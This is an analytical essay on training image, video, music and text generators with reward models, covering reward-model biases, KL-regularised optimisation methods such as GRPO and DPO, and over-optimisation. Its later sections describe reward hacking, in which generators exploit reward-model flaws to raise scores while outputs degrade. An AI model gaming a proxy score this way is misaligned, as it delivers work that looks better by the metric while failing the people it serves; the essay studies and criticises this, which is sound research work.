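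This procedure produces plausible reasons for a choice after the fact, which probably resembles what Nisbett and Wilson described in people. The check establishes that a justification points to the right image, but not that it gives the voter's actual reason. Still, the procedure seems to help. On a recent test of image preferences, RationalRewards scored 64.2%, against 57.4% for a copy trained on the larger model's critiques without the votes. The larger model scored 64.1% with no special training, so the main gain over it is about the same accuracy from a model a quarter of the size. Gemini 3 Pro, a commercial model from Google, scored 74.4%.

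A written critique may also have little to do with the score that follows it. When Gambashidze and colleagues replaced their first model's reasoning with the fixed sentence "I have finished thinking", its accuracy went from 72% to 73%. They then trained another version, which they rewarded when a second model would have picked the right image after seeing the images and the reasoning but not the final answer. This version scored 76% with its reasoning and 70% without it. Developers should test a model with its reasoning replaced before they rely on its explanations.

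### What the scores mark down

Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reward Models for High-quality Image Generation*, argue that common reward models undervalue richly detailed images, and they blame CLIP and BLIP. These models learned to match pictures with captions, so they favour an image that contains what the caption says and little else. Ba and colleagues approximate CLIP's score as

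$$\text{score} \approx \frac{S}{\sqrt{T\,(S+E)}}$$

where $S$ is the information that the image and the text share, $T$ is the information in the text, and $E$ is the extra information in the image, such as texture and atmosphere. Take a request with 4 units of information, all of which the image shows. With 5 units of extra detail the score is $4/\sqrt{36}$, or 0.67. With 12 units it drops to 0.50, although the picture fits the request just as well.

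To test this, they took pairs of images that people had judged in Pick-a-Pic and added a third image to each pair. A language model added detail to the original request, and a newer generator drew the third image from the expanded request.

| Model | Prefers the image people chose to the one they rejected | Prefers the detailed image to the one people chose |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 64.3% | 52.8% |
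| ImageReward | 64.6% | 58.0% |
| HPSv2 | 67.0% | 71.6% |
| PickScore | 74.8% | 75.4% |
| LAION predictor | 50.9% | 77.8% |
| Ba and colleagues' model | 66.4% | 100% |

The last column is weaker evidence than it looks, because Ba and colleagues assumed that the detailed image was always the best of the three. Some people who ask for a red chair may want a plain picture of one. A perfect score on a question of taste also suggests that their model may have learned to recognise the newer generators' pictures. The model did worse than PickScore on the pairs that people had judged.

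Still, the explanation is plausible. CLIP and ImageReward, which are supposed to suffer from the problem, barely favoured the detailed images, while the LAION predictor, which scores images without using the request, favoured them more than any other existing model. Every model in the table favoured the detailed image more than half the time, and the lowest figure for any model tested was 48.4%, for a version of BLIP not in the table. So it would be more accurate to say that these models give too little credit for detail than that they always penalise it.

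Reward models can also penalise a style that the user asked for. *Position* (2025), a paper arguing that universal standards of beauty narrow artistic expression, tested HPSv3 on deliberately unpolished professional photographs, each paired with a clean generated picture of the same subject. HPSv3 strongly favoured the clean pictures, even though the request used for scoring described the unpolished style.

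*Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (2026) scored 16,000 edited portraits with seven reward models and found that they gave attractive faces higher scores whatever the caption said. The effect was weaker in ImageReward, perhaps because its annotators' instructions put the least weight on personal preference. If voters like attractive faces, a reward model that favours them is predicting correctly. But when someone asks for a picture of a tired bus driver, a closer match to the request may get a lower score.

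*Bias at the End of the Score* (2026) compared images that differed mainly in the subject's apparent race or gender, and found that HPS and ImageReward generally ranked White subjects highest. The results of such audits can depend on the images used. In *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference*, Xu (2026) lightened and darkened the skin in otherwise unchanged pictures. On AI-generated faces, the LAION predictor appeared to favour darker skin strongly. On photographs of real people, the difference was less than a sixth as large and went the other way, and the predictor mostly favoured the unaltered photograph. This doesn't contradict the finding about race, because changing a person's skin lightness isn't the same as showing someone of another race.

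Music scorers can take a similar shortcut. Xu cites work by Zhang and colleagues showing that a model trained to rate music used genre as a stand-in for quality. Such a model could still appear to agree with listeners. Suppose half the test pairs mix two genres, and listeners prefer the track from the better-liked genre in 80% of those. A model that relied only on genre would be right on 80% of the mixed pairs and half of the rest, or 65% overall, about as accurate as ImageReward was on pictures. But it wouldn't help a producer choose between two takes of the same song, so a fair test of a music scorer should include pairs from the same genre.

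### Judging prose with the errors removed

Text reward models often learn from pairs in which one answer contains a mistake. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) introduced WritingPreferenceBench, first released in October 2025, to test how well these models judge style. Two creative-writing instructors planned the tasks, which range from poems to advertising copy, and 20 language models wrote five responses to each. A filter removed responses with serious grammatical errors, factual inconsistencies or clear departures from the request. Annotators then scored the rest from 0 to 3 for creative quality. The final set has 1,200 English and 600 Chinese pairs.

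The figures below are averages of the separate models' results.

| Type of model | Models tested | English | Chinese | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward models that output only a score | 4 | 52.3% | 53.1% | 46.8% to 62.6% |
| General language models asked to choose | 14 | 55.5% | 52.0% | 42.0% to 68.7% |
| Reward models that write out reasoning first | 3 | 67.0% | 62.1% | 50.3% to 81.8% |

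The paper's summary gives the accuracy of reasoning reward models as 81.8%, but only one of them scored that high, and only in English. Another of the same size, which also writes out its reasoning, scored 56.8%. General language models that reason at length did no better than other general models. So I don't think the results support the paper's suggestion that reasoning is what a model needs to judge style. Something else about the best model's training probably matters more.

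The low scores in the first row are also weaker evidence against reward models than they seem. One of those four models was built to score mathematics, and its English results match those of another of the four in seven of eight genres, which looks like a copying error. The test shows that general-purpose reward models don't automatically transfer to creative writing, but it doesn't rule out that a reward model could learn to judge it. Spangher and colleagues' direct model learned a fair amount about Reddit stories from Reddit votes.

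The controls are also looser than they sound. The preferred English texts vary in length three times as much as the rejected ones, which couldn't happen if the texts in each pair were closely matched in length. Each pair also needed at least two of its three annotators to prefer the same text, but this always happens unless some of them score the texts equally, so the rule removes ties more than disagreements. The highest attainable accuracy may therefore be well below 100%.

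*Beyond Correctness* emphasizes how much scores vary between genres. For example, the mathematics model got 18.2% on Chinese poetry and 61.5% on Chinese role-playing. But nearly all the scores for Chinese poetry are multiples of one eleventh, which suggests that there were only 11 pairs. Choosing at random on 11 pairs would typically give a score about 15 points away from 50%. On English scripts, 13 of the 14 general language models chose the annotators' rejected script more than half the time, so the models may share a taste that the annotators didn't. However, that result appears to rest on only 23 pairs.

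*Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) presents LongJudgeBench, which tests language models as judges of long texts. Its creative-writing part samples the same pairs, so it checks the result with newer judges but no new writing. The judges averaged 57.8%, and the best reached 63.9%. Giving them a rubric made almost no difference on average.

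Chen and colleagues also showed each pair in both orders. Without a rubric, GPT-4o-mini reversed its choice when the order changed on 78.7% of the pairs, DeepSeek-V4-Flash on 62.0% and Kimi-K2.6 on 10.6%. A judge that reverses its choice is right in one order and wrong in the other, so it scores 50% on those pairs. Excluding them raises DeepSeek's agreement with the annotators from 58% to about 72%, but Kimi's only from 56% to 57%. A developer could run DeepSeek on both orders and send the pairs on which it reverses its choice to a person, though that would be more than half of all pairs.

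## How a generator is trained towards a predicted score

Developers train the generator to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly, usually with a penalty for moving away from the reference model, which is the generator as it was before training on judgements. The simplest method, maximising the score alone, would leave only one output for each request, the one with the highest score. Everyone who asked for a cat in red moccasins would get the same cat, quite possibly one that the reward model overrates.

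### The objective and its solution

For a request $x$, the trained generator gives each possible output $y$ a probability $\pi(y|x)$, and the reference model gives it $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)$. The usual aim is to find the generator that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

where $r$ is the reward model's score. The KL divergence is the average, over the trained generator's outputs, of the logarithm of the new probability divided by the old one. It is zero if the probabilities haven't changed, and it becomes large if the generator often produces things that the reference model almost never did. The number $\beta$ converts this distance into units of score.

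The objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y|x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

In words, multiply each output's old probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, then divide by the total of these products, $Z(x)$, so that the probabilities add up to 1 again. To see why this is the best possible, solve the formula for $r$ and put the result into the objective, which becomes

$$\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*\big)$$

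The first term doesn't depend on the trained generator, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the objective is highest when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$.

Suppose the reference model can answer a request with only three outputs.

| Output | Score | Old probability | New probability, $\beta=1$ | New probability, $\beta=0.25$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.6 | 0.28 | 0.002 |
| B | 1 | 0.3 | 0.38 | 0.052 |
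| C | 2 | 0.1 | 0.34 | 0.946 |

With $\beta$ at 1, the multipliers are 1, 2.72 and 7.39. The products are 0.6, 0.82 and 0.74, and dividing each by their total of 2.15 gives the fourth column. C has the best score, but B remains more likely because the reference model produced it three times as often. With $\beta$ at 0.25, C's multiplier is 2,981 and the generator produces C almost every time. The average score rises from 0.5 to 1.06 when $\beta$ is 1, and to 1.94 when $\beta$ is 0.25.

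Always producing C would give an average score of 2 and a KL divergence of 2.30. With $\beta$ at 1, the objective would be −0.30, worse than the 0.5 from leaving the generator unchanged. With $\beta$ at 0.25, it would be 1.42, just below the maximum of 1.44.

So $\beta$ controls how large a lead in score an output needs to make up for being less likely under the reference model. A lead equal to $\beta$ multiplies one output's odds against another by 2.72. Doubling every score has the same effect as halving $\beta$, so a developer who changes reward models can't assume that the old $\beta$ still suits. An output that the reference model could never produce keeps a probability of zero whatever its score, and one that the reference model produces a million times less often than another needs a lead of 13.8 times $\beta$ to become equally likely.

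Nobody can apply the formula directly to pictures or stories, because $Z$ is a sum over every possible picture or story. Developers instead approximate the formula or pursue the same goal in another way.

### Picking the best of n samples

One method leaves the generator unchanged. For each request, the developer generates $n$ outputs, scores them and keeps the best. This requires only samples and scores, so it works even if the developer rents the generator and cannot modify it. But every request costs $n$ times as much to answer.

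In the example, the best of four samples is C whenever C appears, which happens with probability $1-0.9^4$, or 34%. That matches the result for $\beta=1$. But A is chosen only if all four samples are A, which has a probability of 13%, compared with 28% for $\beta=1$, so the two methods don't produce the same mixture. Getting C as often as with $\beta=0.25$ takes 28 samples.

*RewardDance* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) used ByteDance's image generator, Seedream 3.0, to compare selection with training. People checked whether each image contained the key elements of the request. Seedream scored 74.1 out of 100 by itself, 80.5 when a large reward model selected among its candidates, and 84.8 after training with a reward model of the same size. Selection gave about 60% of the improvement that training did. The selection method was more elaborate than best-of-n because it dropped unpromising candidates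 before they were finished.

### Passing the reward's gradient back

Best-of-n uses the reward model only to rank finished works. Because a reward model is a neural network, a developer can also use it to calculate a gradient, which describes how a small change to each pixel would alter the score and which changes to the generator's weights would produce those pixel changes.

Most image and video generators turn random noise into a picture over a series of denoising steps. ReFL (reward feedback learning), which appeared with ImageReward in 2023, stops at a late step chosen at random. The generator predicts the finished image from there in one step, the reward model scores the prediction, and the gradient goes back through that step alone. DRaFT, which Kevin Clark and colleagues published the same year, sends the gradient back through the whole series, or through only the last few steps to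 save memory.

With these methods, a generator learns a lot from each picture, because the gradient contains a direction for every pixel, whereas a score is only one number. But the reward must have a gradient. An object detector's count has no useful gradient, and a commercial model that returns only a written verdict doesn't provide one. Wu and colleagues get around this for a model that answers in words by asking it whether one image is better than another and using the probability it assigns to "yes" as the reward.

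ReFL can use only the late steps, when a picture is clear enough to score, so it tends to improve fine detail more than composition. Following the reward model's gradient can also lead the generator directly to any weakness in that model. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier researchers who suspected that this makes ReFL and DRaFT more vulnerable to these weaknesses than methods that use only the score.

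### Treating denoising steps as actions

DDPO, which Kevin Black and colleagues introduced in 2023, needs only the score. It treats each denoising step as an action, with a reward after the last one. At each step the generator predicts the average of the next, slightly cleaner image, and the sampling program adds random noise of a known size. This makes the probability of the step taken easy to calculate, although the probability of the finished picture is very hard to calculate. Training makes the steps that led to high-scoring pictures more likely and the others less likely. The same scheme suits text generators, since a language model already gives a probability to every word it might add.

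Someone still has to decide what counts as a high score. Earlier methods often trained another network to predict the score to expect. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which the Chinese company DeepSeek developed for language models, instead uses the average score of a group of outputs for the same request, as in the training of FLUX.2-dev described earlier. Each score $r_i$ becomes an advantage

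$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{s}$$

where $\bar r$ is the group's average and $s$ its standard deviation. If four pictures score 1, 2, 2 and 5, their advantages are −1, −0.33, −0.33 and 1.67. The training step pushes hardest towards the last one.

Scores of 2.01, 2.02, 2.02 and 2.05 would give the same advantages, so training can amplify differences that no viewer would notice. If all four scores are equal, the model learns nothing from the group. For Qwen-Image-2.0, Xu and colleagues select requests partly by how widely the scores within each group vary.

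Flow-GRPO and DanceGRPO brought this method to newer generators in 2025. Many of these use flow matching, in which the initial noise fully determines the finished image, so the steps have no probabilities to adjust. To create them, Flow-GRPO adds fresh noise at each step in a way designed to preserve the overall distribution of images. DanceGRPO applies the method to video as well as still images.

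The noise also makes the KL penalty easy to calculate. The trained generator and the reference model predict different averages, $\mu$ and $\mu_{\text{ref}}$, but the noise has the same size $\sigma$ for both, so the divergence at each step is

$$\frac{\lVert\mu-\mu_{\text{ref}}\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

Developers vary this part a good deal. *The Image as Its Own Reward* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) measures the distance from the generator's previous state, which limits each update but not the total drift. *Towards Hallucination-Free Music* (2025), a paper on song generation, sets $\beta$ to zero for GRPO, so only other limits, such as those on the size of each update, restrain the generator.

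Training is slow mainly because it requires generating so many pictures. The published Flow-GRPO models learned from groups of 24 pictures. To save time, training used 10 denoising steps per picture instead of the 40 used for testing.

### What training adds to selection

Zhang and Liu (2026), in *What Does RL Post-Training Teach Text-to-Image Models?*, measured how many pictures from the original generator are needed to match one from the trained generator. They compared Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium before and after Flow-GRPO, using 553 requests that weren't in the training data and an automatic judge that checks whether the right objects appear in the right number, colour and position. For single objects, pairs of objects, counts and colours, it took between 4 and 10 pictures. Training had mostly made the original generator's good results more frequent, as the formula for $\pi^*$ suggests.

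For spatial relations, by contrast, such as "a cup left of an umbrella", the original generator got 16% of the pictures right and the trained one 94%. Even the best of 128 pictures from the original generator didn't match a single picture from the trained one. For 31 of these requests, the original generator failed in all 32 attempts, but the trained one succeeded 93% of the time.

This is surprising for a method that learns from its own successes, because if a generator succeeds 1% of the time, 79% of groups of 24 contain no success to learn from. Zhang and Liu explain the result by the generator's use of the same weights for every request. The generator sometimes puts a dog to the left of a chair, and what it learns from those successes also changes how it arranges cups and umbrellas.

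Using the same judge to choose the best of eight pictures from the original model recovered 41% of training's improvement on spatial relations and 90% on everything else. For some purposes, a developer who can generate eight samples for each prompt may not need to train. But an automatic judge that checks for cups and umbrellas doesn't measure how much people like a picture, and we can't tell from these results whether making a book cover livelier is more like counting objects or arranging them.

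The experiment also shows what the KL penalty preserves. The original generator draws "a purple bear" as a purple toy, which the judge marks wrong because its detector labels the toy "teddy bear", although some users would have been happy with it. The generator trained with the penalty kept drawing the toy. One trained without the penalty drew the kind of bear that the judge marks correct, but always in the same pale style.

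Mao and colleagues object that a KL penalty limits how much a generator can improve. In principle it must limit the predicted score, because training gives up some reward to keep the generator close to the original model. But the loss was negligible in Zhang and Liu's test, where 91% of pictures were correct with the penalty and 92% without it.

### Learning from pairs without a reward model

In 2023 Rafael Rafailov and colleagues found a way to skip the reward model. Their method, DPO (direct preference optimisation), starts from the solution above and works backwards. If we know how training changed an output's probability, we can recover its score, apart from the term with $Z$. That term is the same for every output to one request, so it cancels when we compare a winner $y_w$ with a loser $y_l$:

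$$r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)}$$

The earlier table confirms this. With $\beta$ at 1, C's probability rose to 3.43 times its original value and A's fell to 0.464 times. The ratio of these two numbers is 7.39, whose natural logarithm is 2, the same as C's lead over A in score. DPO puts the right-hand side into the same Bradley–Terry loss that developers use to fit reward models. Training then adjusts the generator itself until its implied scores predict people's choices.

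DPO needs recorded pairs and the reference model, but no new samples during training. In *Towards Hallucination-Free Music*, it ran on 8 graphics processors, while GRPO needed 32. But GRPO took a sixth as many training steps, so the difference in total computing may be less than fourfold.

The disadvantage is that the generator learns only from existing works. As it improves, the old pairs resemble its current output less and less, whereas GRPO always compares fresh samples. The DPO loss also depends only on the gap between winner and loser, so training can make the winning picture less likely as long as the losing picture's likelihood falls even more.

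Diffusion-DPO, by Bram Wallace and colleagues (2023), adapts the method to image generators, for which the probability of a finished picture is hard to calculate. It adds noise to the winning and losing pictures and measures how accurately the trained generator and the reference model remove it. The training loss falls when the trained generator improves on the reference model more for the winning picture than for the losing one.

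Each pair changes the generator less as the generator comes to favour the winner. *Linear-DPO* (2026) argues that this happens too soon for images, before training has improved the fine details, and proposes a different loss.

A generator trained without a reward model can still learn from automatic scores instead of human judgements. *DiffRhythm+* (2025) trains its song generator on pairs made up of the best and worst songs in each generated batch, as rated by an automatic scorer, and keeps only the pairs with a large enough gap in scores. The generator learns to make songs that the scorer rates highly, even where those ratings are wrong, much as it would with a reward model.

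By 2026, GRPO had become common for training image generators. According to *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026), Qwen-Image and JoyAI-Image use Flow-GRPO. *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes an adapted form of GRPO with separate reward models for different qualities. Xu and colleagues trained one generator to make images and another to edit them, then trained a single generator to imitate both. This combined generator gained 93 rating points for editing in public votes, which implies that voters would prefer its edits to the original's about 63% of the time. *Wan-Image* (2026) uses different requests for reinforcement learning than for the fine-tuning before it, so that the generator can't earn high scores by repeating memorised pictures.

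### From MusicRL to WanSong

*MusicRL* (2024), by Geoffrey Cideron and colleagues at Google, was the first large attempt to train a music generator on listeners' choices. The team started with MusicLM, which composes audio piece by piece as a language model writes text, and collected 300,000 pairwise comparisons from its users. They trained a reward model on these comparisons, then used it to train the generator with reinforcement learning. Human raters preferred the result to the original MusicLM. Their favourite was a version that combined the users' choices with automatic rewards for sound quality and fit to the request. The team also found that sound quality and fit explained only part of what people preferred, which is a reason to collect listeners' verdicts as well.

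WanSong, a recent successor from the Chinese company Alibaba, generates songs of up to five minutes with the vocals and backing on separate tracks. *WanSong v1.0 Technical Report* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how annotators compared songs for musicality, accuracy of the lyrics and fit to the request. The developers trained a reward model for each quality. They then trained WanSong with both DPO and ReFL, since it produces music by removing noise, as image generators do.

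Chen and colleagues used DPO first because it gives the generator feedback at every level of noise, including the early steps that determine a song's overall structure. They then used ReFL for the details. The reasoning is sensible, but they publish no comparison with the opposite order or with either method alone.

They also don't publish a test in which listeners compare WanSong before and after this training, so the training's effect on human preference is unknown. They compare WanSong with Suno, a leading commercial song generator. On their own musicality scorer, trained on 80,000 songs annotated by people, WanSong scores 5.49 out of 10 and Suno's version 5.5 scores 4.31. On the musicality scales of two outside scorers, WanSong and Suno's version 5 score almost the same.

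Chen and colleagues reasonably prefer their own scorer because the outside ones were trained on far fewer songs, about 2,000 and 11,000. But WanSong was also trained for musicality as Alibaba's annotators judged it, which could explain much of its lead on Alibaba's scorer. A blind vote among listeners would be more convincing than that lead.

### ByteDance's video generators

The evidence of a gain is better for video. *Seedance 1.0* (2025), a technical report from ByteDance, describes how annotators picked the best and worst of several clips on one quality at a time. The best clip also had to at least match the worst on the other qualities. This rule stops a reward model from learning, for example, that lively motion goes with distorted hands.

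ByteDance's team trained three reward models. One scores how well a clip fits the request and whether bodies and objects keep their shape, another scores motion, and the third scores the beauty of selected frames. The team then used gradients to train the generator to raise a combination of the three scores, as in ReFL. They alternated between training the generator and updating the reward models to keep the reward models current with the generator's new clips. The team says this worked better than DPO or GRPO, but gives no figures for the comparison.

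Wu and colleagues, also at ByteDance, measured what this kind of training achieves. They started from the version of Seedance 1.0 that had learned from selected videos but not yet from a reward model, and trained it with ReFL and a new reward model. People compared clips from before and after and judged the new one good (better), the same or bad (worse). The result is

$$\text{GSB}=\frac{G-B}{G+S+B}$$

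where $G$, $S$ and $B$ are the numbers of each verdict. With the largest reward model, the gain was 49% for clips made from text and 47% for clips that start from a given picture. If a tie counts as half a win, 49% means that the trained generator won 74.5% of comparisons.

That seems far better than the roughly 60% that the image generators got in public votes. But the comparison measured how well each clip matched the text, not which clip people would rather watch, and a generator can get much better at following instructions while its clips remain dull.

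The gain for text-to-video rose steadily with the size of the reward model, from 28% with 1 billion parameters to 49% with 26 billion. Wu and colleagues don't give margins of error. If each of the benchmark's 300 requests received one verdict, each figure would have a margin of up to ten points, so the overall trend is more reliable than the differences between neighbouring sizes.

A reward model's accuracy on pairs like its training data did not reliably predict how useful it would be for training a generator. For images, the reward model with 4 billion parameters predicted people's choices on such pairs 65.4% of the time, and the one with 2 billion parameters 69.4%. Yet training Seedream 3.0 with the larger model raised its score to 79.5, compared with 75.3 for the smaller one. On pairs from other datasets, the larger model was slightly more accurate, at 71.9% against 69.6%. Wu and colleagues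 conclude that developers should test reward models on unfamiliar pictures. This makes sense because training soon produces pictures unlike those that people judged. However, the FLUX.1-dev generator did about equally well with either reward model.

ByteDance released a successor, Seedance 2.0, in February 2026. According to *Seedance 2.0* (2026), experts rated the look of its clips 3.67 out of 5, compared with 3.19 for version 1.5, and in April the model led Arena's public text-to-video ranking by 79 points. The developers also asked people to tell its clips from real footage and used the answers to adjust its visual style. The products compared also differ in architecture and training data, so these results don't show how much of the improvement came from training on human judgements.

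## What happens when the predicted score is pushed too far

The formula for the best possible generator assumes that the reward model's scores are correct, so training makes an overrated output more common, just as it would a good one. Over-optimisation, also called reward hacking, is training that keeps raising the predicted score after people's appreciation has stopped rising or begun to fall.

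In the earlier example, a generator had three possible outputs, A, B and C, which a reward model scored at 0, 1 and 2. Suppose the score for C is wrong, perhaps because C is a brightly coloured cat with five legs, and people actually value the outputs at 0, 1 and 0.

| Generator | Average score | Average value to people |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| $\beta=1$ | 1.06 | 0.38 |
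| $\beta=0.56$ | 1.50 | 0.30 |
| $\beta=0.25$ | 1.94 | 0.05 |

Training helps at first because it takes probability away from A and gives some of it to B. The value to people peaks when $\beta$ is about 1.1. By the time $\beta$ has fallen to 0.56, the average score has tripled, but people like the output no more than they did before training. The score rises throughout, so a developer who watched only the score would miss the decline in value.

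The turning point follows a general rule. If $v$ is the value to people and $r$ the score, then for generators given by the formula

$$\frac{d\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[v]}{d(1/\beta)}=\mathrm{Cov}_\pi(v,r)$$

So lowering $\beta$ a little further helps only if better works still tend to get higher scores among the generator's current outputs. At the start most outputs are A or B, which the reward model ranks correctly. Later nearly all of them are B or C, which the same model ranks in the wrong order. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes how strong training causes the same problem on a larger scale by moving a generator towards outputs that were rare in the reward model's training data, where its scores are least reliable.

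### A proxy that leaves something out

The error about C could be bad luck. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, asked when a decline is bound to happen. They describe the world as a list of attributes, and people want more of each. Once the limited resources are used up, more of one attribute means less of another. Each attribute also has a lowest possible level. The proxy rises with some attributes and does not include the rest, and an optimiser raises the proxy as far as the resources allow.

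Their first theorem is that if this process converges, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its lowest level. The proof is that otherwise the optimiser could reduce a missing attribute slightly, use the freed resources to increase an attribute that the proxy counts, and get a higher score.

The second theorem gives conditions under which this does serious harm. It assumes that value to people and the use of resources both rise continuously with every attribute. It also requires compactness: for any level of value, the states that reach that level within the available resources form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, no attribute can grow or shrink for ever without total value dropping below that level. Full optimisation then takes total value to or below any chosen level, however low, if any one of the attributes that the proxy omits can fall far enough. Without compactness there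 is no such guarantee.

One of their examples is a site that recommends content and has four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The site's total value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The best result is 5 of each, for a total of 20. Maximizing a proxy that adds up only revenue and engagement gives 7.07 of each and none of the other two, for a total of 14.1.

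In *Against Proxy Optimization*, a forthcoming philosophy paper, Neth finds two limits to the second theorem. First, an attribute missing from the proxy may not be able to fall far enough to outweigh the gain in the others. In his example, people value happiness and beauty equally, but the proxy counts only happiness. Starting from 2 of each, optimisation ends with about 4.25 of happiness and no beauty, a small gain overall. Starting from 3 of each, it causes a loss. Second, compactness rules out any measure of value with a lower bound, although a proxy can do harm in those cases too.

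The theorem doesn't strictly apply to pictures or stories. Appreciation probably has a floor, because a picture that everyone hates can't get much worse. A reward model also receives the whole picture, so its usual fault is weighing qualities wrongly rather than leaving them out. And making colours brighter doesn't obviously use up anything needed to draw a hand well. But the reasoning behind the theorem, that nothing in the training protects a quality the score doesn't register, still applies.

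### The first measured curves

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI published the first systematic measurements in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Asking people to judge outputs at every stage of training would have been very expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model instead. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences between pairs of text answers, then optimised a language model against a smaller reward model and used the gold model to measure how the "true" score changed.

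The smaller models' scores kept rising, but the gold score rose, levelled off and then fell. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the reference model, the gain in gold score was close to

$$d\,(a-b\,d)\quad\text{for best-of-}n,\qquad d\,(a-b\ln d)\quad\text{for reinforcement learning}$$

Here $a$ is roughly how much the first steps help, and $b$ is how quickly the errors build up. The best-of-$n$ curve peaks at a distance of $a/2b$ and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. Larger reward models and more training comparisons generally gave higher peaks.

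These curves measure how far one model departs from another, so they don't capture errors that the gold model shares with the smaller ones. The texts were also answers to ordinary instructions, not fiction. But the basic shape is the one in the table above.

### Four rewards and the same damaged pictures

Hong and colleagues looked at what over-optimisation does to pictures. They trained Janus-Pro, an image generator from DeepSeek, with four different rewards:

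- HPS, the model of human preference described earlier.
- Grounding DINO, an object detector that checks whether the requested things are in the picture.
- HPS and Grounding DINO together.
- ORM, a language model fine-tuned to judge whether a picture matches its request.

Each reward mostly raised its own measure and others like it. Training with Grounding DINO or ORM raised those scores but lowered HPS and the scores for beauty and image quality. Training with HPS raised HPS and the beauty score but made the objects and their arrangement less accurate, and after about 1,200 steps the measures began to collapse. Combining the rewards gave steadier, more moderate gains. Three other scores, including PickScore, did not rise consistently under any of the rewards.

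The pictures changed in ways that fit the rewards. HPS and the combined reward led to vivid, over-saturated colours, while Grounding DINO and ORM led to plain scenes with the objects in the middle. All four rewards also produced the same kind of damage, such as bent tennis rackets, extra limbs and, in one picture, a human body merged with a bear's head.

To find out why no reward had prevented this, Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of pictures. Both pictures in a pair were for the same request, but only one was damaged. They checked which picture each scorer rated higher, counting a tie as half right.

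| Scorer | Undamaged picture higher | Tie | Damaged picture higher | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 53% |
| LAION aesthetic predictor | 84 | 0 | 118 | 42% |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 68% |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 65% |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 | 58% |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 | 56% |

Guessing would give between 87 and 115 correct answers about 95% of the time, so HPS's result is indistinguishable from guessing. The aesthetic predictor did slightly worse than guessing, which suggests that something about the damaged pictures raises its scores. Grounding DINO and ORM instead gave the two pictures the same score about 70% of the time, but when the scores differed, they were right about three times in four. In GRPO, a tie gives the generator no training signal to avoid the damage.

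### A repair from 200 examples

Hong and colleagues' remedy, ArtifactReward, asks an existing model that reads images and text whether a picture contains unrealistic flaws, and uses the probability of "no" as the score. They improved the question rather than retraining the model, and needed only about 200 labelled pictures to do it. A program collected the pictures the model got wrong, had a language model work out why and rewrite the question, and kept the versions that did best on the labelled pictures. The final question lists flaws to look for, such as odd lighting and badly blended objects, and tells the model to ignore deliberate artistic effects.

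ArtifactReward was right on 80% of the 202 pairs. Hong and colleagues don't say that they kept these pairs separate from the examples used to improve the question, so its accuracy on new pairs may be lower. They then added ArtifactReward to the other rewards and trained the generators again. GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model that can also read images, scored the results.

| Generator and reward | Fit to request | Realism | Beauty |
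|---|---|---|---|
| Janus-Pro 1B, untrained | 0.242 | 0.355 | 0.379 |
| With HPS | 0.296 | 0.452 | 0.612 |
| With HPS and ArtifactReward | 0.300 | 0.576 | 0.547 |
| Janus-Pro 7B, untrained | 0.434 | 0.547 | 0.553 |
| With HPS | 0.416 | 0.475 | 0.653 |
| With HPS and ArtifactReward | 0.426 | 0.661 | 0.582 |

Adding ArtifactReward made the pictures more realistic but lowered the beauty score of generators trained with HPS. Hong and colleagues attribute the drop to less exaggerated colour. If they are right, the lower score may not mean the pictures were worse. When Grounding DINO was the main reward, adding ArtifactReward raised the beauty score.

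The table also shows that training with HPS alone wasn't always harmful. By GPT-4o's scores, the smaller generator improved in all three respects, while the larger one's images became more beautiful but less realistic and followed requests slightly less well. A weak generator may have so much room to improve that even a flawed reward helps it, at least for a while. But GPT-4o is also a model and wasn't among the scorers tested on the 202 pairs, so it may have missed some of the damage too.

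Mao and colleagues had people judge images from Stable Diffusion 3 before and after training it with Flow-GRPO on PickScore. The PickScore rating rose from 21.70 to 22.82, but the evaluators judged the image quality to be worse. When the researchers trained the model to produce readable lettering, its lettering accuracy rose from 0.58 to 0.91, but the evaluators rated the images lower for both beauty and quality.

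### Uninvited people and anime

Over-optimisation can change the content and style of images without making them look damaged. In *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 with a new reward model and tracked PickScore as an outside check. The reward and PickScore rose together at first, but PickScore later stalled or fell. By step 780 the generator was sometimes adding unrequested human figures, and had drifted towards an anime or illustrated style when the prompt didn't call for realism.

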